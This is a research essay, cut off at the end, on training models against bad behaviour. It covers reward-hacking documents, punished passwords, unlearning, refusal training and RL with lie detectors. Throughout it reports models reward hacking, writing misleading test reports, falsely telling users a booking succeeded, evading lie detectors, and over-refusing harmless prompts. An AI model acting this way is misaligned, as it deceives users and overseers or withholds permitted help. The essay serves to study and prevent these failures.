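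The training would also give the agent practice at writing misleading reports on request, which could make it better at deceiving even while it rarely lied. The evidence on this is mixed. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to follow instructions that asked for the bad behaviour, but the model trained on abusive Reddit replies became less abusive when asked to be mean. Nobody measured whether the bad behaviour became more skilful.

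### Describing what the model does

All these methods train on the bad text itself. A developer could instead train on text that discusses the behaviour without showing it. Hu, Wright and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that violates the intent of the request. They used two sets of invented documents, neither of which contained an example of it. One set described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never does it.

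They then gave the models tasks such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, where exaggerating its features or playing down reported faults counted as a hack. Both hacks are close to near-miss deception. They also checked the models' written reasoning for signs of pursuing reward.

| | Before | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
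| Largest model: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Training on the documents made the models behave more as the documents described, but the documents saying that Claude doesn't hack also made the largest model think about reward more often. Hu and colleagues trace this to documents claiming that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. Those documents encouraged the right behaviour but gave a motive for it that the developers didn't want.

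The benefit was small. It lasted through further reinforcement learning for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but not through SFT on ordinary conversations. In a version of Haiku with only minimal further training, Hu and colleagues found that the documents about a hacking Claude increased deceptive behaviour, while the documents about an honest Claude had no effect on it. A developer could still write documents in which the coding agent always mentions skipped tests. These would contain no misleading report for the model to copy but, judging by these results, they probably wouldn't make the agent much more honest.

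## Passwords a model was trained never to produce

Warned examples and inoculated answers both train a model to write the bad text in some setting, so it isn't surprising that the text can reappear. It would be more worrying if a model could learn to write text that training had only ever punished. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether this can happen.

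Roger, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a practical case in mind. A coding model stumbles on an unknown bug in its developer's software and exploits it to get a higher score. The developer can't fix the bug, so it gives that run the lowest possible reward. The model may then remember the bug to avoid it, and may exploit it somewhere else.

The experiment used random passwords in place of bugs. A model can't work out a random password and won't have read it before, so if it becomes more likely to write that password, the information must have come from the training.

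### Punishing 2,560 passwords and then rewarding most of them

Roger used Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights, and passwords of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. In the first phase, Roger trained the model with SFT to write a random password after the word "regular". The 8,192 training passwords were all different, so the best the model could do was give each of the 26 tokens an equal chance.

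In the second phase, Roger used DPO to make 2,560 forbidden passwords less likely after "regular". Each training pair ranked a random password above a forbidden one. In the third phase, he trained the model to produce 95% of the forbidden passwords after "reverse", while still using DPO to penalize all of them after "regular".

| Passwords | After "regular" | After "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never repeated | Rewarded | Not trained |
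| 2,432 forbidden | Punished | Rewarded in the third phase |
| 128 forbidden, held back | Punished | Not trained |

The test measured how likely the model became to write the 128 held-back passwords after "reverse". Their probability would have risen if the model had learned to write after "reverse" whatever it avoided after "regular", but not if it had only learned a list of 2,432 passwords.

The passwords became 13% more likely on average over eight runs. If there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would occur fewer than three times in 10,000.

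### How much of the passwords came back

The 13% applies to each token. Guessing at random gives the correct next token a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%, and the trained model gave it about 4.3%. Over 16 tokens this adds up to

$$1.13^{16} \approx 7$$

so a typical held-back password became about seven times as likely as a random guess. But a random guess is right about once in $4 \times 10^{22}$ attempts, so nobody would ever have seen the model write one. Measured as information, a password contains $16 \log_2 26 \approx 75$ bits, and the model's predictions recovered fewer than 3 of them.

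Even this gain was temporary. Roger measured it at the point in the third phase when the held-back passwords were most likely, and they became less likely afterwards. Picking the best moment slightly exaggerates any result, but random passwords measured the same way stayed just below chance, so the choice of moment can't explain the gain.

The decline makes sense, because only the 2,432 rewarded passwords ever followed "reverse" in training. Further training would therefore tend to remove any probability the model gave to the other 128. The experiment shows that punished text can affect what a model writes elsewhere, but not that the effect lasts.

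### Why avoiding a password means storing it

A model that has never seen a password already has almost no chance of producing it. DPO still rewards the model for making a forbidden password less likely, because it compares the probabilities of the preferred and forbidden passwords as a ratio, which can keep growing even when both are tiny. The preferred passwords are random and never repeat, so the model can't learn to make them more likely. It can raise the ratio only by making the forbidden passwords less likely, which requires distinguishing them from all the others.

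The first three tokens of a password are usually enough to identify which of the 2,560 passwords it is. To make the rest of that password less likely, the model then has to lower the score of the correct next token and leave the scores of the other 25 unchanged. This requires information about which token comes next, the same information the model would need to write the password.

Roger illustrates this with a toy circuit. One part recalls the next token of a memorised password, another part responds to the prefix, and a third multiplies their outputs. In symbols, the change in the score of token $v$ is

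$$\Delta z_v = s\,m_v$$

where $m_v$ is large for the remembered token and near zero for the others, and $s$ is −1 after "regular" and +1 after "reverse". Training on some of the forbidden passwords could set $s$ to +1 for all of them, including the 128 held back.

If Pythia had learned this circuit exactly, it would have reproduced the held-back passwords almost perfectly. In the comments on a post about the experiment, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger doubts that the real mechanism is that simple and suggests that the effect may be "leakage" from the passwords that training did reward. Another commenter proposes that the model doesn't just learn to avoid each password but also groups them as "these are the things to avoid saying", which would make the whole group easier to recall. The forbidden passwords have nothing in common except that training punished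 them, so if rewarding some makes the model produce others, the punishment probably linked them.

Something similar can happen without any training. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) gave five leading models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and had them write a story. The word never appeared, but a second model could match stories to secrets up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models instructed to actively hide the word steered their stories away from it, and the second model could detect that too.

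### Conditions for the effect

During the second phase of training, Roger froze the half of the network nearest the output, which forced the model to store the passwords in the earlier half. If it had stored them in the last layer, the later training would have had no layers after it in which to reverse their effect. Without the freezing, or without separate prefixes, the model did no better than chance on the held-back passwords. Roger expects the freezing to matter less in much larger networks.

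The effect also disappeared in some Pythia models, and when the held-back share reached 25%. The share probably matters because following a general rule increases the loss more when more passwords are held back. If 5% are held back, a model that gives equal probability to every forbidden password after "reverse" puts 5% of its probability on the held-back ones, which adds only $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ to its loss on each password. At 25%, the increase is 0.29, so training pushes the model harder towards learning exactly which passwords to produce.

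The third phase is the condition least like ordinary honesty training, where nobody deliberately rewards the forbidden outputs. But a developer might do something similar by training an agent not to write misleading test reports and later training it to write some as test cases for a lie detector. The password results suggest that this second round could also lead the agent to reproduce misleading reports that appeared only in the first.

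### Punished text in more realistic training

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment or a version with a larger effect. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from December 2025, still describes it as a toy experiment. The essay groups it with results in which training a model to show some of a character's traits also brings out the others. In one of these, researchers used invented documents to introduce a reward-seeking character, then trained the model to show some of the character's habits, and the model began to show others too. These effects look more substantial, but the model learned about the character from descriptions rather than from punishment.

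A related experiment suggests that larger models might generalise in this way more readily. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements linking made-up names to famous people. Statements with one tag were always right, and those with another were always wrong. When the models then trained on new statements, they made more use of those with the reliable tag. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion weights and grew with model size. Roger acknowledges that an earlier version of the paper probably influenced the password experiment. But the paper tests whether a model trusts a statement, not whether it reuses something that training has punished.

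There is better evidence that realistic preference training leaves a trace of the answers it makes less likely. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) compared answers' probabilities before and after training and looked for rejected answers that had become unusually unlikely. Their score is the chance that a rejected answer from the training data looks more suspicious than one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. Mistral-7B scored 0.76 after DPO training on programming questions, but it had already scored 0.61 before preference training, so penalizing the rejected answers may not account for all of the result.

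With reinforcement learning in place of DPO, the figure was only 0.52. Roger had expected long reinforcement learning runs to have the same effect as DPO, since the two methods in theory have the same objective. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, unlike DPO, usually gives the rated answers only to a separate reward model, and the language model receives only that model's scores.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) counted an example as memorised if the trained model completed it almost word for word and a model that hadn't seen it did not. After direct SFT on about 3,500 pieces of code, the model had memorised 17.6% of them. When the same code was used only to train the reward model, the figure was 0.9%. A method closely related to DPO gave 18% to 20%, although in different models. All these examples were labelled positive,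 so the study doesn't test punished text, but in RLHF a punished example would also reach the model only through the reward model's scores.

A developer worried about a set of subtle deceptions could therefore train the grader on them and keep them out of the agent's own preference pairs.

### Deceptions the model didn't already know

Most deceptions, unlike a random password, are something a capable model can already produce. If it could write "every test that ran passed" on request before training, punishing that sentence teaches it little that is new. Roger makes the same distinction about jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. These mostly bring out things the model could do before that training, so they aren't evidence that it learned from punished text. Roger also says the passwords don't support the "Waluigi effect", the hypothesis that teaching a model a rule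 makes it more likely to break the rule.

Two other findings fit this distinction. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to memorise a secret during SFT depends on how easily it can work the secret out from the context. If the secret is missing from the input, the model can memorise it after very few repetitions. Feng and colleagues found a much weaker trace of rejected answers, about 0.6, when the task was to write positive film reviews. They attribute this to the task being easy enough for a large model to learn the general pattern without memorising examples.

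Penalising a model's own mistakes seems to work almost entirely by bringing out abilities it already has. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers and ignoring right ones. Qwen3-4B, answering without its usual written reasoning, reached 94.0% on the MATH test, close to the 94.5% it scored with reasoning before training. The penalty shifts probability to answers that were already likely, so it helps only if one of them is good. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) shows this limit on logic tasks where the models started out weak. Rewarding right answers worked better there than penalising wrong ones.

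On-policy training can still punish a new trick, but only as often as the model happens to find it, as in Roger's example of the bug. An off-policy dataset can repeat the same trick as often as the developer likes, and each forbidden password appeared 60 times.

Before using such a dataset, a developer could estimate how much of it is new to the model. One rough measure is

$$-\log_2 p(y \mid x, r)$$

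where $y$ is the misleading report, $x$ the task and $r$ a request to mislead the user. If the model would write the report once in eight attempts when asked, the report contains 3 bits of new information, against 75 for a password. The measure also counts unusual wording as new, and it fails if the model refuses the request. It may be more useful to collect a hundred misleading reports from a model that will comply and check whether the same tricks appear.

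A model is least likely to already know the tricks that depend on private facts. Suppose the company's test viewer shows a skipped test as a pass whenever the test's name begins with an underscore. A negative example in which an agent renames the 2 skipped tests reveals this flaw to the model, much as Roger's punished run reveals the bug. The developer would do better to fix the viewer, or at least leave that example out.

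The choice of examples can also reveal private information, even when the model already knows every trick in them. If a developer collects only the misleading reports that a particular lie detector missed, the collection shows which kinds of deception get past that detector. The model may have known how to write all of these reports without knowing which ones would work.

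## What unlearning and refusal training leave behind

A capable model could probably write most misleading test reports before anyone trained it not to, so punishing those reports teaches it little about how to deceive. The training may also leave most of that ability in place. Developers want the model to lose the ability, but an ordinary test can't distinguish a model that has lost it from one that has merely stopped using it. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in unlearning and in refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. Most of their work concerns dangerous knowledge or offensive language, because it is easier to check whether a model retains these than whether it can still deceive.

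### Pushing a text's probability towards zero

The simplest way to make a model unlearn a text is to run ordinary training backwards. SFT changes the weights to raise the text's log-probability, and gradient ascent makes the opposite changes. The developer collects the unwanted texts in a "forget set" and minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. A probability can keep shrinking towards zero forever, and its logarithm then falls without limit, so the training never reaches a point where the loss is as low as it can go.

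Gradient ascent also pushes hardest on text that the model has already stopped writing. Each step lowers an unwanted token's score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so the push has half its full strength at 50% and 99.9% of it at 0.1%. These pushes change the same weights that produce everything else. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on its own in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. Even the forgetting got worse after a brief improvement, because it was measured by comparison with a model that had never seen the texts, and such a model doesn't write gibberish.

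Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO with the preferred answer left out:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

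which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is about two thirds once a text is a thousand times less likely than before, and 12% once it is a trillion times less likely. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent carries the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

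Both methods were tested on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 made-up authors. Llama-2-7B-chat was first trained on all the biographies and then trained to forget some of them. When the target was 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with further training on the other authors worked. The resulting model was statistically hard to distinguish from one that had never been trained on the forgotten biographies, and it kept most of its general ability.

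When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the model answered as fluently as before and in the same form, but got the details wrong. This counts as success for unlearning, because a model that had never been trained on the biography would also have guessed. It is a worse result for someone who wants an honest model. An agent trained with NPO against "every test that ran passed" might switch to "every test in the project passed", which is fluent and false. Models trained to answer "I don't know" had a different problem, because they also gave that answer to common-sense questions.

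### Whether the knowledge is gone

Comparing outputs can't separate a fact that a model has forgotten from one that it withholds. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter standard a year after Roger's password experiment. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning has really removed the date, the weights afterwards should be no different in that imaginary world. In symbols,

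$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer to the question, $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They collected facts that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and made the model unlearn all of them. A tester then received four fifths of the facts and tried to recover the remaining fifth from the model. The tester couldn't work out the missing facts from the ones provided, so any that were recovered must still have been in the weights.

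They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent combined with training on text worth keeping, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on unwanted topics, and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the tester recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method, as long as the unlearning hadn't lowered the model's accuracy elsewhere by more than 5%. Most of the knowledge clearly survived, though the percentage slightly overstates how much because it includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

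Facts the model had learned recently were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger trained it on invented people's birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods left less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is not far above the score from guessing among four options. They suspect that such late training changes a model only superficially. If the same holds for deception, a trick a model picked up from a developer's collection of bad examples may be easier to remove than its general ability to leave things out. But they tried only one set of recent facts, and the third method failed on that set too.

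The researchers also built a model that was supposed to conceal some birthdays and not others, to check that their test could find well-hidden knowledge. They stored the birthdays in one half of the network and trained only the other half to suppress them, so they knew the information was still present. Accuracy on the concealed birthdays was 35% before the test and 83% after it.

The test needs independent facts, and a skill doesn't divide into separate facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of something they couldn't test. Deception is probably another, because someone who knows several ways to write a misleading report can easily think of more.

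The difficulty has persisted since these 2024 results. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods for AI agents, describes a similar tradeoff. Methods that change the weights can badly damage a model's general ability, while methods that intervene only when the model runs may suppress its outputs but leave the underlying information intact.

### The same outputs from different weights

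Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) did study abilities in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on all four operations of arithmetic. For each, they also trained a twin that never saw the unwanted material, which was Korean for the first model and multiplication and division for the second.

They then trained the first model to copy its twin's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable, which is the best an unlearning method could do if judged by behaviour. But when they taught both models the missing skill, the first model learned it much faster than the twin. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned the skill about as slowly as the twin. All three had behaved alike before they were taught the skill, so the first model's head start must have come from its earlier training in it.

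A possible remedy is to make a model unlearn something and then train a fresh model to imitate it, which is called distillation. In these experiments, the fresh model learned the old model's behaviour but few of the abilities that the old model had kept and stopped showing. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computing power and only partly randomises the old weights. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much computing power. The results were weaker on a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B and weapons-related knowledge. The model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation.

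Honest reporting is much harder to separate from misleading reporting than Korean is from English, because an agent can't reliably warn a user about 2 skipped tests unless it has some idea of what the user would conclude without the warning. A fresh model that learned to report honestly would therefore have learned most of what it needs to mislead. Distillation might still remove particular tricks, provided the old model no longer used them.

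### Leaving the material out

A developer can also avoid the problem by never training the model on the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored the harmless ones.

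The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of a test of this knowledge, and their other abilities showed no decline. They also resisted attempts to teach them the material over 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Models with safeguards added after training could resist less than a tenth as much. However, the filtered models could still use the relevant passage if it was in the prompt.

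O'Brien and colleagues then tried to improve on filtering by adding deliberately false documents to the training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two versions of the biology texts, one close to the accurate text with errors a non-expert wouldn't notice, and one with obvious distortions. The researchers expected the false documents to make the real knowledge harder to learn. The documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge test.

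If the rewriting worked, a false document can't teach a correct fact. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit flaws in the test. This is plausible because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test. However, O'Brien and colleagues had removed many of the questions that a model could guess. Irrelevant wrong answers also raised scores in Hamdan and Yuret's experiments.

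The false documents carried no label, and training made the model more likely to produce them, so this doesn't test the effect of showing a model material as a negative example. No study described here filters a text out of one model's training data and penalises the same text when training another. The closest is Korbak and colleagues' work on toxic language, where marking bad sentences worked better than leaving out bad documents.

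That appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. Filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents. It works less well for propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any special information. They point to other projects that filtered out toxic or harmful text and found that some of the filtered models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, which may be because a model needs to have seen insults to learn what to avoid.

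Deception involves both a general tendency and specific knowledge. No filter could remove every advertisement, excuse and evasive press release from the internet, and a model that had never read one could still mislead by omission, for example by ending a sentence too early. For this general tendency, showing bad examples as bad may be better than hiding them. Filtering is better suited to specific knowledge that few texts mention, such as the underscore flaw in the company's test viewer.

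### Toxic components that training bypassed

A different Lee looked inside a model to see what preference training had changed. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of components that add something to the hidden state $h$. Their combined contribution is

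$$\sum_i a(h \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that component $i$ adds, $k_i$ is the pattern it responds to, and $a$ is a function that stays close to zero unless the hidden state matches the pattern. Some of these $v_i$ make swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the hidden state made the model's writing less toxic, which confirms that they matter.

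For each training pair, GPT-2 continued a sentence from Wikipedia normally, and a steered version of it wrote a toxic continuation. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke bad language. DPO barely changed the model's toxic components. Many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the hidden state so that it matched those components' patterns less often, which Lee and colleagues describe as bypassing them. A small edit to the model raised the toxicity score back to 0.458.

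They suggest that the pressure to stay close to the reference model is responsible. The model has to become less toxic while otherwise changing as little as possible, and bypassing the components that produce toxic text changes it less than removing them would. The same pressure would preserve a model's ability to deceive. However, toxicity is an easier case than deception because it lies largely in the choice of words. A misleading claim such as "Every test that ran passed" contains no suspicious word, so researchers may not find a distinct set of components for deception.

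### Models that state falsehoods about what they know

Researchers created all of these suppressed abilities to study them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied models whose developers had suppressed information for reasons other than research. Several Chinese companies train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked about these subjects, the models sometimes refuse, leave out key facts or state falsehoods.

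Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on such subjects and compiled over 1,500 facts that good answers would contain. The smaller of their two main models, from the Qwen3 family, stated 26% of the facts correctly over ten attempts at each question. After training that encouraged honesty on unrelated subjects, it stated 73%. None of the training data mentioned the sensitive subjects, so the model must have known the facts already. The 26% isn't typical of these models, because Casademunt and colleagues picked questions on which a related model had been especially inaccurate.

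The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models judged those answers nearly as accurately as an uncensored model did. But when asked directly whether it had just said something inaccurate, the smaller model said yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) gives a hint of how uneven this suppression can be. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false statements on similar subjects. An 8-billion-parameter model gave a much higher probability to the true statement that the Chinese government had deployed troops against protesters in 1989 than to a false alternative. On a more provocative item, it gave a false statement a higher probability than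 the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre, by almost the same margin. These are different facts, so the model may have learned one better than the other.

Outsiders can only infer how the developers trained these models. They may have penalised true answers, rewarded approved ones, or both. Suppressing knowledge has produced models that deceive, which suggests that suppressing one kind of output can also make a model less honest. Some of the methods that drew out true answers seem to have worked by weakening the suppression, without making the models more honest in general. No method eliminated all the falsehoods.

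### Harmless requests that look harmful

Refusal training has to deal with harmless requests that look harmful and harmful requests that look harmless. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" resembles a request for help with murder, but it is a question about stopping a program. A model that declines to answer it is over-refusing.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones. Most of the unsafe prompts differ from a safe one by a small edit, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process". They are meant to catch models that do well on the safe prompts by never refusing anything. Mistral 7B more or less did this, since it also complied with some of the most dangerous requests. The table gives the results for the safe prompts. A partial refusal is one that also contains some kind of answer.

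| Model | Refused fully | Refused partially |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 replied that it couldn't help anyone obtain illegal drugs. Röttger and colleagues call this "lexical overfitting", meaning the model reacts too strongly to particular words. That can't fully explain the refusals, because Llama often identified a prompt as being about a video game and still refused. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts set in safe contexts such as video games.

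More safety training doesn't necessarily help. *DART* (2026) summarises a later benchmark, OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts, on which models with more aggressive safety training also refused more harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) finds the same link within a single training run, where refusals of toxic prompts and of prompts that only seem toxic rise and fall together. It traces this to the gradients, the directions in which each prompt pushes the weights. If a step of size $\eta$ makes the model more likely to refuse a prompt $x$, the log-probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes by roughly

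$$\eta\,\langle g(x),\, g(x') \rangle$$

where $g$ is the gradient for each prompt. When the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, teaching the model to refuse one prompt also teaches it to refuse the other. Similar internal processing also caused the trouble when Razin and colleagues trained Llama to prefer one refusal to another and it ended up refusing less.

A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A better measure is Youden's $J$, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026) applies it to requests about biological research. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested but had a $J$ near zero, so it refused harmless requests almost as readily as harmful ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and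 was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026) reports that a model trained to give a fixed refusal to unsafe requests refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 9.2% of the safe ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.67.

Training on contrasting pairs does seem to help models tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage before safety training in which the model learns to represent toxic and seemingly toxic prompts differently. This reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of political prompts about the same event or institution that differ only in whether they request a factual explanation or persuasion. Training on these pairs sharply reduced refusals of new, harmless borderline prompts, while refusals of harmful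 prompts stayed high. Adding a step to verify the pairs did not significantly improve the results further.

These pairs contrast requests, so the model can learn which ones to refuse without seeing a harmful answer. A developer could train honesty similarly by contrasting test logs. In one log, 2 of the 50 tests didn't run, and the agent learns to write that 48 passed and it skipped 2. In the other, all 50 ran and passed, and the agent learns to say so. Neither report is misleading, and the agent has to read the log to choose between them.

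The second log guards against an equivalent of over-refusal. An agent trained only with penalties for omissions might start warning users about gaps that don't exist. The developer could measure this with $J$ too, as the share of incomplete runs in which the agent mentions the skipped tests minus the share of complete runs in which it raises a needless doubt.

### Whether the training added to the ability

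The strongest evidence that training can make a model avoid a behavior without removing the underlying ability comes from work on toxic components in GPT-2 and on models trained to imitate others that had never learned Korean. In the GPT-2 work, researchers could see that the toxic components were still there. In the Korean work, they could compare the trained model with one that had never learned the language. Deeb and Roger's results support the same conclusion for facts. XSTest and its successors don't bear on it, because they measure which prompts a model refuses, not what it could do if it didn't refuse.

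None of this work shows that negative training made a suppressed ability stronger. If penalising examples of toxic language through DPO had taught GPT-2 more about it, we might expect toxicity to return at a higher level than before. It returned at 0.458, compared with 0.453 originally, a difference too small to mean anything. O'Brien and colleagues did see scores rise after training on false documents, but that training rewarded the model for predicting the documents.

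But these experiments were unlikely to find a gain. GPT-2 could already produce offensive language, and Llama 3 could already recall the dates it was supposed to forget, so the negative examples contained almost nothing new. Roger's experiment, by contrast, used passwords the model couldn't have learned beforehand, and the punished text left a faint trace. To find out whether subtle deceptions are more like the insults or the passwords, a researcher would have to penalise misleading reports that use tricks new to the agent, and measure how well it can deceive before and after.

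## Training that punishes only the deception it detects

When a developer penalises a fixed collection of misleading reports, training covers only the tricks in that collection. In reinforcement learning, the agent may also find a new trick, and if the grader scores it higher than an honest report, training makes that trick more common.

Suppose a grader likes good news but punishes claims that contradict the test log. It gives a reward of 1 to a report that admits to 2 skipped tests, −1 to "all 50 tests passed" and 2 to "every test that ran passed". In a simple model of reinforcement learning, the probability $p_i$ of each kind of report changes at the rate

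$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

where $R_i$ is its reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of everything the agent currently writes. The starting figures below are invented, and the rest follow from the equation.

| | Start | After 1 unit of time | After 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 60% | 66% | 23% |
| Crude lie, caught | 30% | 4% | 0% |
| Near miss, not caught | 10% | 30% | 77% |
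| Average reward | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

At first the training seems to work, because crude lies nearly disappear and honest reports become more common. But once crude lies are rare, the average reward rises above 1. Honest reports then score below average, so training makes them rarer. The agent ends up misleading users in 77% of its reports, up from 40% at the start, even though the average reward rises throughout training.

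*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this kind of process with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that correlated with reward became more common, although the reward function didn't include them.

Training can reward the near miss only after the agent writes it. A report that the agent would write once in a million attempts will probably never appear in a run of 150,000 samples. Earlier training is therefore a concern if it makes such a report more likely, as SFT on warned examples can. If it raises the rate to one in a thousand, users will still hardly notice, but the report will appear about 150 times in a later reinforcement learning run of the same size.

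### Misleading answers that nobody demonstrated

Something like this has happened in training runs that contained no examples of deception. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People given three minutes per answer approved more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With one of the two reward models tested, the judges accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. Wen and colleagues didn't establish whether the model had identified these answers as wrong, so some may have been persuasive mistakes.

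*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which a chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching. The filter mostly discarded bad conversations rather than penalising them, but the effect was the same because the chatbot still learned from the conversations that got through.

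Mixing in general safety data did little to stop a chatbot from encouraging vulnerable users' harmful plans, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought it had worked.

### Rewarding lies that get past a detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the problem in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a lie detector whose accuracy they could control. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

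They counted an answer as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it. The lies are therefore more like "all 50 tests passed" than a near miss, although some got past the detector.

The detector was a simple classifier that took the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as input. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the data and used it to label the rest. They simulated a developer with cheap labellers, who preferred a lie if they didn't recognise it, and expensive labellers, who always preferred the truth. The developer sent the answers that the detector flagged to the expensive labellers. A truthful answer received a reward of 1, an undetected lie received 2, and a detected lie received −1.

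If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average reward for lying is

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

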